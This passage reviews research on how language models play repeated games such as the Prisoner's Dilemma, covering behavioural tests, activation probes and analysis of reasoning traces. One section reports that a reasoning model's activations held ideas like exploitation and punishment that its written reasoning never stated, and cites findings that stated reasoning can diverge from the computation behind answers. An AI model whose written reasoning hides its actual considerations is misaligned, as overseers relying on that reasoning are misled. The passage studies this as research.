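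Akata and colleagues' matches with GPT-4 show why it helps to test a model against several opponents. GPT-4 kept defecting after an opponent defected once, which fits both grim and win-stay, lose-shift. But win-stay, lose-shift would have alternated between cooperating and defecting against the program that always defected. GPT-4 did not alternate, so grim fits better.

Some researchers report fewer than four numbers. *SODE* (2026) uses the probability of cooperating after CC minus the probability after CD. This score is 1 for the last four rules in the table and 0 for the first two, so it can show that a player punishes defection but not which rule the player follows.

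Tewolde and colleagues break moves down by the other player's last move but not by the player's own last move. With a fixed partner, this can make players who never react look as if they were retaliating. Suppose one pair of players always cooperates and another pair always defects. In the combined data, every defection follows a defection by the partner.

### Repeating oneself or copying the other

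To compare "repeat my last move" with "copy the other's last move", a researcher can check how many moves each rule predicts. Here is an invented record:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player** | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| **Other player** | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| **Repeat predicts** | – | C | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| **Copy predicts** | – | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |

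Copying predicts all seven moves and repeating predicts five. But the two rules disagree only in rounds 4 and 6, just after the players made different moves, so the comparison rests on two observations. A player who flipped a coin in those rounds would have a one-in-four chance of matching copying in both.

More rounds don't help distinguish repeating from copying if the players keep making the same move. After another 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, repeating would have predicted 105 of 107 moves, or 98%, almost as many as copying.

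### Four sources of repetition

A model can repeat a pattern for several reasons, which call for different tests:

| Source | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| **A rule recited from training text** | The pattern weakens when the experimenter disguises the game without changing the incentives |
| **A habit that ignores payoffs** | The pattern survives even when new payoffs make it costly |
| **Copying its own earlier moves or messages** | The pattern changes when the experimenter edits only the model's own part of the history |
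| **Behaviour written into the prompt** | The pattern changes when the experimenter removes or reverses the sentence that suggests it |

Reacting to the opponent doesn't rule out the first two sources. A model that has read about tit for tat can punish a planted defection correctly without working out whether punishment pays off in this game. The sources can also combine, since a sentence in the prompt might produce the first move and copying might then keep the pattern going after the experimenter removes the sentence.

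### Asking for a move after every outcome

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem of missing histories by telling the model what both players had done in the previous round and asking for its next move. They did this 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes, and also asked for a first-round move 50 times. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the options were labelled L and R. All five models they tested now have successors.

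| | Closest rule | Where its answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Forgiver | Nowhere |
| **GPT-4o** | Grim | Nowhere |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperated 41 times in 50 in the first round, once after DC and 21 times after DD |
| **GPT-5** | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperated 27 times in 50 after DC |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | Tit for tat with some forgiveness | Cooperated 13 times in 50 after CD, 49 times after DC and 28 times after DD |

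None of the models just repeated its last move, since that would have meant cooperating every time after CD. Four of them always defected after CD.

Fifty identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic and used the same wording in all 50 requests. Adding a sentence saying that each round had a 1% chance of being the last changed Llama's rule to grim, even though this hardly changes a game of "several rounds".

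They then classified the rules. A rule is an equilibrium strategy if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. It is a partner if it also cooperates fully with its copy. It is a rival if no opponent can earn more than it does when the two play each other. Always defect, for example, is a rival and an equilibrium strategy but not a partner.

In an endless match, all five rules are partners. With a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's remain equilibrium strategies. The difference can be tiny. Against Forgiver, a player who always defects earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3, which is exactly what mutual cooperation pays. If the match can end, the 5 points in round 1 give the defector a slight advantage. With a 1% chance of ending, the expected total is

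(5 + 0.99 × 1) / (1 − 0.99²) = 301.0,

compared with 300 for cooperating. So Claude's rule fails the test by one point in 300. When the chance of ending is 50%, the defector expects 7.3 points instead of 6, a much more serious weakness.

### Rules that don't change when the game does

Pal and colleagues tried chances of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the game ending after each round. Claude always used Forgiver and Llama always used grim. GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less in some situations as the chance rose, which theory predicts. But Llama's rule was an equilibrium strategy at all four values, while GPT-5's and Gemini's never were. An equilibrium test can therefore pass a model that ignores the chance of ending and fail one that adapts to it sensibly. The highest chance tested, 50%, only reaches the threshold above which cooperation can't be sustained with these payoffs, so the results don't show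 whether Llama would keep cooperating when cooperation no longer made sense.

Changing the payoffs revealed more. Mutual cooperation paid 10, mutual defection paid *x*, and defecting against a cooperator paid 10 + *x* and left the cooperator with nothing. As *x* rises from 0 to 10, the gain from defecting grows and the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection shrinks. As *x* rose, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver to almost always defecting, and GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim.

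Claude kept using Forgiver for every value of *x* below 10. At *x* = 9, an opponent who always defects against Forgiver alternates between 19 and 9 points, an average of 14, while mutual cooperation earns each player 10. Forgiver averages 4.5 against this opponent, and always defecting would earn 9. Claude's rule reacts to the other player, so it isn't a fixed script, but Claude seems to follow it out of habit, regardless of the payoffs. The unusual payoffs make it less likely that Claude was reciting a rule it had learned for the standard game.

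Prompts could override these rules. Adding "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost always, while "Be a saint" made four of them always cooperate. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, even though the original prompt already defined their reward as their total points. Many experiments include a similar instruction, which may partly explain constant defection in them.

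### Stated rules and actual play

A model's answer to a described round may differ from its move in a real match, where it sees a longer history. Pal and colleagues had the five models play ten-round matches in all 15 pairings. When the models knew only that there would be at least ten rounds, they all cooperated throughout. When they knew there would be exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the others never defected. These matches are consistent with what the models said they would do in the first round and after mutual cooperation. The other outcomes hardly occurred, so the matches can't test the rest of the rules, but inserting defections into the matches would have tested them.

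Describing two earlier rounds instead of one also changed some answers. When Claude saw only one round, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When it saw two, it defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before. Its four probabilities therefore summarise its behaviour with a one-round history, not its complete strategy.

The reverse problem arises when researchers estimate the four probabilities from full matches. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* does this for models that could see up to 20 earlier moves. As Pal and colleagues point out, the estimates are averages over many different histories, so a player using those probabilities wouldn't necessarily play like the model.

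In an experiment by Willis and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out whole strategies in words and then turned them into computer programs. Each program specifies what the strategy does in every situation, but the matches test the program and not the moves the model would choose during play.

### A rigid habit in Rock–Paper–Scissors

The same habit can look skilful or foolish depending on the opponent. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) found an example when they gave models the tasks from earlier experiments with people. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced.

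Each move in Rock–Paper–Scissors can be classified by how it relates to the player's previous one. A player who last chose rock can stay with rock, upgrade to paper, which beats rock, or downgrade to scissors, which loses to it. The moves depended on the previous result in 36 of 90 human records and 63 of 126 model records. People followed a variety of patterns, but many models mostly downgraded after a loss. GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70% of the time.

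Downgrading after a loss isn't irrational in itself. A player who loses with rock has just seen paper, and scissors beats paper. The habit is the best response to an opponent who repeats its last move. Zheng and colleagues tested it against two programs that follow their main pattern 80% of the time after a win or loss:

| | After winning, the program mostly | After losing, the program mostly | People's wins minus losses | Models' wins minus losses |
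|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program 1** | Stays | Upgrades | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| **Program 2** | Downgrades | Stays | +6.4 | −6.4 |

Suppose a model loses with rock against paper and then downgrades to scissors. Program 1 usually plays paper again, so the model wins. Program 2 usually downgrades to rock, so the model loses again. People adjusted to Program 2, but the models mostly didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to win more rounds than it lost against Program 2, by an average of 0.67 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 lost by an average of 20.3. Each model played only three 50-round matches against each program, so the differences between models are uncertain.

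Zheng and colleagues also made winning with rock worth more than other wins, so the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models chose the three moves about equally often. The printed prompt leaves out the exact payoffs and players had to discover them from the results, so the equal split isn't good evidence that they ignored the payoffs.

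### Averages that look human

Zheng and colleagues used Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, and compared games that ended at random with games that had a fixed number of rounds. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves, where δ is the probability of another round.

| | δ = 0 | One round | δ = 0.5 | Two rounds | δ = 0.75 | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 9.2 | 10.3 | 27.4 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 21.4 |
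| **Average of six models** | 33.3 | 16.2 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 37.8 | 24.0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 100 | 37.5 | 100 | 25.0 | 98.7 | 30.5 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The first two columns describe the same game, since a match with no chance of a second round lasts one round. People treated them alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time under one description and 37.5% under the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning a possible future encourages models to cooperate.

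At δ = 0.75, people and models both cooperated about 38% of the time on average, but the models' average combines some that almost always cooperated with others that almost never did. Either a fixed script or a strategy could produce DeepSeek-R1's low cooperation rates. Defecting is the best move in a single round, but R1 also defected at δ = 0.75, where repetition could have sustained cooperation.

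Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a similar mismatch in a much larger group. They put copies of one model in a network of 625 players, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours, and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to the human results. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and Llama in 29.1%, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But cooperation rates varied much more from player to player among people (a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points) than among the copies of Llama (6.9).

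The models also reacted differently from people to their neighbours' previous moves. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the players with ones who chose at random, the group's ups and downs became more like those in the human data, but the difference in how players reacted to their neighbours remained. Adding random players can therefore improve the fit to a human average without making any player reason more like a person.

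### Copying from the history

A language model continues text, so a long list of its own defections might make it more likely to defect again, whatever the other player does. Few experiments have tested this in games.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, come closest. They had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 earlier rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it fell from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80.

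To test whether the length of the history or its content had reduced cooperation, the researchers took a Trust Game with 80 visible rounds and replaced all but the two most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, although the prompt still contained 80 rounds. Content therefore mattered, but the edit changed both players' moves, so cooperation would have risen whether a model was copying its own past moves or returning its partner's cooperation.

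To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs histories in which the two players behave differently. The experimenter could show a model 20 rounds in which it always cooperated and the other player always defected, and then the same rounds with the roles reversed. A model that repeats its own past moves would cooperate after the first history and defect after the second, while a model playing tit for tat would do the opposite. Such one-sided histories may look implausible, so a useful second test would be mixed histories in which both players cooperated equally often. No game experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have edited only the model's own moves over a long history.

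*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six recent models without another player. Each model was asked to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, with its earlier choices either shown or hidden. Seeing their earlier choices made five of the models avoid repeating a letter. They switched in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with 50% for a coin. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 in 48 for a coin.

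In Battle of the Sexes, a player following a fixed script of alternating moves would look like one who is taking turns fairly. An experimenter could tell the two apart by having the partner choose the same option twice in a row and checking whether the player adjusts.

Foster also found that a model can repeat a move when it has no earlier moves to copy. He asked Gemma 4 to play a one-off game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, and he started a fresh conversation for each question. In the first player's role, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all 40 times for 65 of the 72 versions of the prompt. When the payoffs gave it no reason to prefer either option, it chose the one listed first in all 1,440 replies. So a model that makes the same move for ten rounds may just be giving the same answer to nearly the same question each time.

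Research outside these games offers more precise ways to measure the effect. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) predicts a pricing agent's next choice as a mixture of two parts, one based on its own recent prices and one on a search for better prices. The weight on the first part, from 0 to 1, measures inertia. A high weight doesn't necessarily mean the agent is copying its earlier prices, because it may keep a price that is still profitable.

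*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a request to a software tool just after seeing it fail. It compares the probability of each possible next action before and after the failed request appears in the prompt. The failed request is never the most likely next action until it appears there, and then it often is. A researcher could use the same method in a game by adding one of the model's past moves to the history and measuring how the probability of repeating it changes.

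Messages need a separate test, because a player could copy its earlier wording while choosing its moves strategically. An experimenter could keep all the moves in the history but replace the player's earlier messages with paraphrases. If the player's new messages followed the paraphrased wording while its new moves stayed the same, it would be copying its phrasing but not its strategy.

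## What written reasoning and internal activations add

A planted defection can show that a player reacts to its opponent, but moves alone don't show what the player has worked out about the opponent. Researchers therefore also study the reasoning that models write before moving and their activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. This evidence can support three different claims: that the model's text mentions the opponent's strategy, that the model has an accurate belief about the strategy, and that this belief determines the move.

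Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, and the options are A (cooperate) and B (defect). One model writes that the opponent might be playing tit for tat or might always defect, but when asked for probabilities, it gives 90% to always defect. Its text mentions the right strategy, but its belief is wrong. A second model gives 95% to tit for tat and chooses A, the best reply, but it chooses A in almost every game, so its accurate belief has no effect on its move. Swapping the labels would reveal this, because the model would still choose A, which would now mean defecting.

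### Reading a belief from activations

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests the second and third claims with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Anyone can download these models and record their activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

Most of their tests use repeated games with two actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 10. The opponent chooses action A with a fixed probability, whatever the model does. The model sees the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds, and has to answer with a single letter. The researchers also use a three-player poker game with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which four players give one-word hints about a secret word that one of them doesn't know.

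To read a model's belief about its opponent, the researchers train a probe, a small separate program whose only input is the activations just before the model answers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the totals predict the opponent's true strategy as well as possible. For the repeated games, the researchers trained probes on 65% of 4,000 matches, used 15% to choose the settings and tested on the remaining 800. If a probe predicts well in matches it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the strategy in an easily accessible form.

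The researchers compared the probes with asking the model directly. The probes were more accurate for four of five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. Asking worked better for the fifth, the secret word. The researchers had no trained probe for it and instead measured how closely the activations resembled the network's representation of each word.

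Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models have more accurate beliefs than they report. But the probes learned from many solved examples, while the models had to answer without examples or written reasoning. Training an equally simple correction on the models' answers would make the comparison fairer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, reported much more accurate beliefs in almost all tests.

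A probe might also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on the payoffs and moves. This predictor did almost as well as the probe when predicting the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the share of rounds in which the opponent chose A. It did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, which suggests that the network had done part of the calculation for those.

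### Harder inferences and longer matches

In another test, the prompt said that the opponent was one of two types. In the first and easiest version, the types differed in how often they chose A. In the second, each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds. In the third, the types differed in their payoffs, so the model had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy and compare it with the history. With the larger models, the probes identified the type in more than 75% of matches in the first version and in less than 65% in the second. In the third, the accuracy of some probes was close to chance.

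The models played best in the third version, where the type was hardest to decode. With payoffs included in all three versions, Llama chose a best response there 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, both more often than in the first version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the history and payoffs directly, without identifying the type.

Ties are another possible explanation. As in the Chicken example, when an opponent mixes two actions in equilibrium, the other player's two actions are equally good. In the prompt the paper prints, both actions earn about 6.4 points against the first type's equilibrium strategy and about 6.1 against the second's. If many matches were like this and ties counted as correct, the models could have scored highly without any insight.

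The researchers also checked whether beliefs change by the right amount after each move. Suppose one type chooses A with a probability of 0.28 and the other with a probability of 0.63, as in one of their prompts. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. In general,

log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log [P(move | type 2) / P(move | type 1)].

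The probe's readings before and after a round give the left side, and the known strategies give the right side. Llama's changes were about the right size in early rounds but later became too small. If they were half the correct size on this logarithmic scale, an A would multiply the odds by only 1.5. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. The beliefs that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 reported showed the same decline, but it was slower. A short match can therefore overstate how well a model would track its opponent in a long one.

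In round 15, probes could recover the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's activations much more easily than the moves in between. This is another reason to vary the round in which a defection is planted.

### From belief to move

To measure how well the models used their beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games. This share is a poor measure of how much the models lost, because the comparison uses the probabilities that the model gives to both actions, so even a model that chose the better action with a probability of 99% would have a slightly lower expected payoff than the best response.

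Llama gained only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. If its accuracy didn't depend on the stakes, it chose the better action about 67% of the time. Always choosing the best response to the decoded beliefs would have gained almost all of the remaining improvement.

The decoded belief is about the opponent's strategy, which the simple predictor could estimate almost as well from the record. So the result mainly shows that the models failed to combine a rough count of past moves with the payoffs. The prompt also said that players might adapt, although this opponent never did. A model that took that possibility seriously might have had a reason to give up points in the current round.

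The gap also appeared with the models' stated beliefs, so it doesn't depend on the probes. It was much smaller for the newer GPT-5.4 mini, which also answered without written reasoning. A best response to its own stated belief would have increased its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

A payoff gap doesn't show whether a belief influences the move. To test this, the researchers shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a particular opponent strategy. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, this moved the model's play closer to how it plays when the opponent really uses that strategy, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

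The decoded belief therefore has some influence on the models' choices in the repeated games, but the effect is unreliable. The models may base their choices on a more complicated pattern that only partly overlaps with what the probe detects. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that the models would still be failing to use accurate information they have.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves more strongly, but did not consistently increase their payoffs. But in Akata and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 coordinated better after predicting its partner's move. This may be because taking turns with a predictable partner is easier than calculating expected payoffs from random numbers.

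### Action labels and framing

Some of the bad moves came from a preference for a letter. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was the best response, Llama gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. Llama still preferred A after the order of the options was swapped, whereas Gemma 4 preferred the first option in Foster's experiment. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced the bias. GPT-5.4 mini preferred B, while the models that reasoned in writing mostly had no letter preference.

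The labels had little effect on the model's beliefs. Probes and direct questions were about as accurate when the letters were swapped or replaced by Z and Y. So changing only the labels could produce large changes in play even though the model's information about its opponent stayed the same.

The researchers also presented the repeated games as business decisions by a chief executive and The Chameleon as a search for a corporate spy. The main patterns in the models' beliefs remained, although the smaller models became much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy. These reruns covered how models form and update beliefs, so they don't show whether a realistic setting changes how well the models act on those beliefs.

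### Following the reasoning sentence by sentence

The models in these tests mostly had to answer immediately. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube) studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model that writes a long chain of reasoning before each move. The model played 50 matches of a thirty-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs, against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, grim and a player who chose at random. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70%.

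The researchers interrupted the reasoning after every sentence and asked which of the five strategies the opponent was using and which move the model would make. They recorded the probability of each possible answer. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those at the end:

| Opponent | Identified before | Identified after | Best move before | Best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
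| **Always cooperate** | 1.7% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 83.3% |
| **Always defect** | 90.6% | 96.0% | 34.2% | 93.6% |
| **Random** | 0% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 86.8% |
| **Grim** | 9.7% | 20.7% | 40.7% | 87.9% |
| **Tit for tat** | 49.3% | 51.4% | 71.3% | 35.2% |

The model rarely identified the random player but usually made the best move against it, so a good move is weak evidence of an accurate belief. Defecting is the best reply to all three opponents that ignore the model's moves. Before reasoning, the model would have defected about 30% of the time against each of them and against tit for tat. After reasoning, this rose to between 83% and 94% against those three and 65% against tit for tat. The increase helped the model against the three but hurt it against tit for tat.

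The model's beliefs about its opponent still seem to have affected its play somewhat. Against tit for tat, it was more likely to cooperate in rounds where it identified the opponent correctly. Its mistakes in the other rounds were partly excusable, because ten visible rounds of mutual defection are consistent with tit for tat, always defect and a grim player who has already been provoked. Cooperating once would show whether the opponent copies the model's moves. The model loses 1 point by doing this if the opponent keeps defecting, but if the opponent plays tit for tat, returning to cooperation permanently raises the expected total from 3.3 points to 7.

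In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the correct answer had appeared earlier in the reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret this as the model abandoning a correct belief. But the readings can change sharply from one sentence to the next, so in a long chain the correct answer may briefly rank first without reflecting a stable belief.

The model's beliefs about its opponent usually settled before its intended move. The belief reading reached its final value 29% of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always defected and 88% of the way through when it played tit for tat, while the move settled at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the intended move better than the other way around. This fits the idea that beliefs guide moves, but the prompt may also explain the order, because it asked the model to think first about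 what the opponent would do and then about which action would serve it best.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed single sentences from finished reasoning and measured how much this changed the model's predictions of the later sentences, which they left in place. In one round, removing the sentence that noted the opponent's constant cooperation changed the predictions of later sentences about the opponent's type. The experiment did not test whether changing a belief changes the model's move. Testing that would require replacing the sentence with a false one and letting the model continue from there. They leave intervening on activations to future work.

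### What the written reasoning leaves out

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model never wrote down. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a layer's activations make the model more likely to write later. For every position in the text, they recorded the 20 highest-ranked words and searched them for groups of related terms.

| Group | Examples | Detected but never written |
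|---|---|---|
| **Being a victim** | sucker, naive, vulnerable | 96.9% of rounds |
| **Exploitation** | exploit, exploited | 73.9% |
| **Punishment** | punish, retaliate | 70.6% |
| **Risk** | betray, gamble, risky | 46.8% |
| **Reciprocity** | mirror, tit, mutual | 2.4% |

In one match against tit for tat, "exploit" appeared in the readings 605 tokens before the model wrote the word. The model then defected in that round.

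The percentages probably exaggerate how much the written reasoning omits. A chain of 1,000 tokens gives 20,000 candidate words at each layer, so a group of words can appear at least once by chance. A model can also write "they took advantage of me" without using any word on the list. Searching for equally common words unrelated to the game would show how many matches to expect by chance. Chance alone doesn't explain the readings, though, because punishment words appeared more often against the random player (74% of the sections of reasoning) than against always defect (56%).

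Research outside these games also finds that written reasoning can be misleading. Sobotka and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models give plausible explanations unconnected to the computation behind their answers. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that reasoning models often settle on an answer early, so the rest of the text has little effect. In their own experiment, however, the move could still change until almost the end of the reasoning. The importance of written reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so researchers need to measure it in each experiment.

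### Scoring behaviour, reasoning and communication

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores what players do, what they write about their decisions and what they say to each other. Eleven models and 50 people played 24 games, from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf and poker. Most games had one version with messages and one without, and each pair of models played 50 matches per version.

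The three scores come from different procedures:

- **Behaviour:** fixed rules calculate quantities such as payoffs, cooperation and retaliation from the moves.
- **Reasoning:** Claude Opus 4.5 reads the short explanation that a player gives for each move and rates features such as planning, deceptive intent and attention to the opponent.
- **Communication:** an AI judge sorts each message into one of 15 categories, such as promises and threats, and rates its clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and consistency with later actions.

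The judge rates each text five times, and the program takes the median of the numerical ratings and the most common category. To check the judge, three experts annotated 200 matches, and Xie and colleagues report strong agreement. They also tried another judge model and reworded the instructions, and found no significant preference for longer explanations or particular developers. For the 15 categories, they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between two people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This supports the categories but doesn't test the judge's use of them.

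The table shows average scores out of 100 for the six hardest games, which involve hidden information:

| | Behaviour | Reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 83.2 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| **Gemini 3 Deep Think** | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| **GPT-5 pro** | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale** | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
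| **People** | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The main finding is that models built for long reasoning explain their moves well but communicate badly. The two Gemini entries use the same underlying model according to the paper's list, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from the reasoning setting. But the judge sees only the models' short explanations, not their hidden reasoning, so the results don't show how much these models deliberated.

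Xie and colleagues also say that people are more consistent across the three scores, especially in the hardest games. People's scores are closest together in poker, at 72, 70 and 68. But averaged over all six hardest games, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude are closer together than people's. Similar scores don't prove coherence, since a player could score 80 on all three while its messages contradicted its moves.

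The scores show almost no cases of good behaviour with poor reasoning. In the 12 games for which the paper lists separate results, no player's behaviour score exceeds its reasoning score by more than five points. The closest case is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and then defected. The judge's rating of Kimi's self-interest rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in rounds 4 to 9 and 94 in the last, while the rating of Kimi's prosocial motives fell from 88 to 28.

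The model's explanations revealed a change that its first nine moves did not. The reasoning was selfish but sound, since both players knew which round was the last and defecting then earns more. The model's behaviour score for that round was only 12, even though it played soundly.

The reasoning score may also miss errors. The judge gives full marks for a feature when the text contains explicit support relevant to the decision. A player that wrongly describes a tit-for-tat opponent as always defecting could therefore score well for attention to the opponent. The judge sees the public history and might notice the mistake, but the score mainly reflects whether the text discusses the opponent and depends less on whether the discussion is correct.

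An evaluator could test whether the judge rewards vocabulary over accuracy by giving it pairs of explanations for the same move, one that names the wrong strategy in fluent game-theory language and one that describes the opponent correctly in plain words. The judge fails the test if it scores the first higher. The evaluator should also record whether the explanation came before or after the move, because one written afterwards may only justify a choice already made. The premeditation rate requires the plan to come first, but it still relies on what the model writes.

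Outside researchers cannot use probes or steering on closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the companies behind them do not give access to activations. But they can still test whether a stated belief affects the move. They could keep the history and payoffs the same, and tell the model in half of the prompts that the opponent plays tit for tat and in the other half that it always defects. If this changes the moves in the right direction, the model can act on a belief that someone else supplies, though it may still ignore the beliefs it forms on its own.
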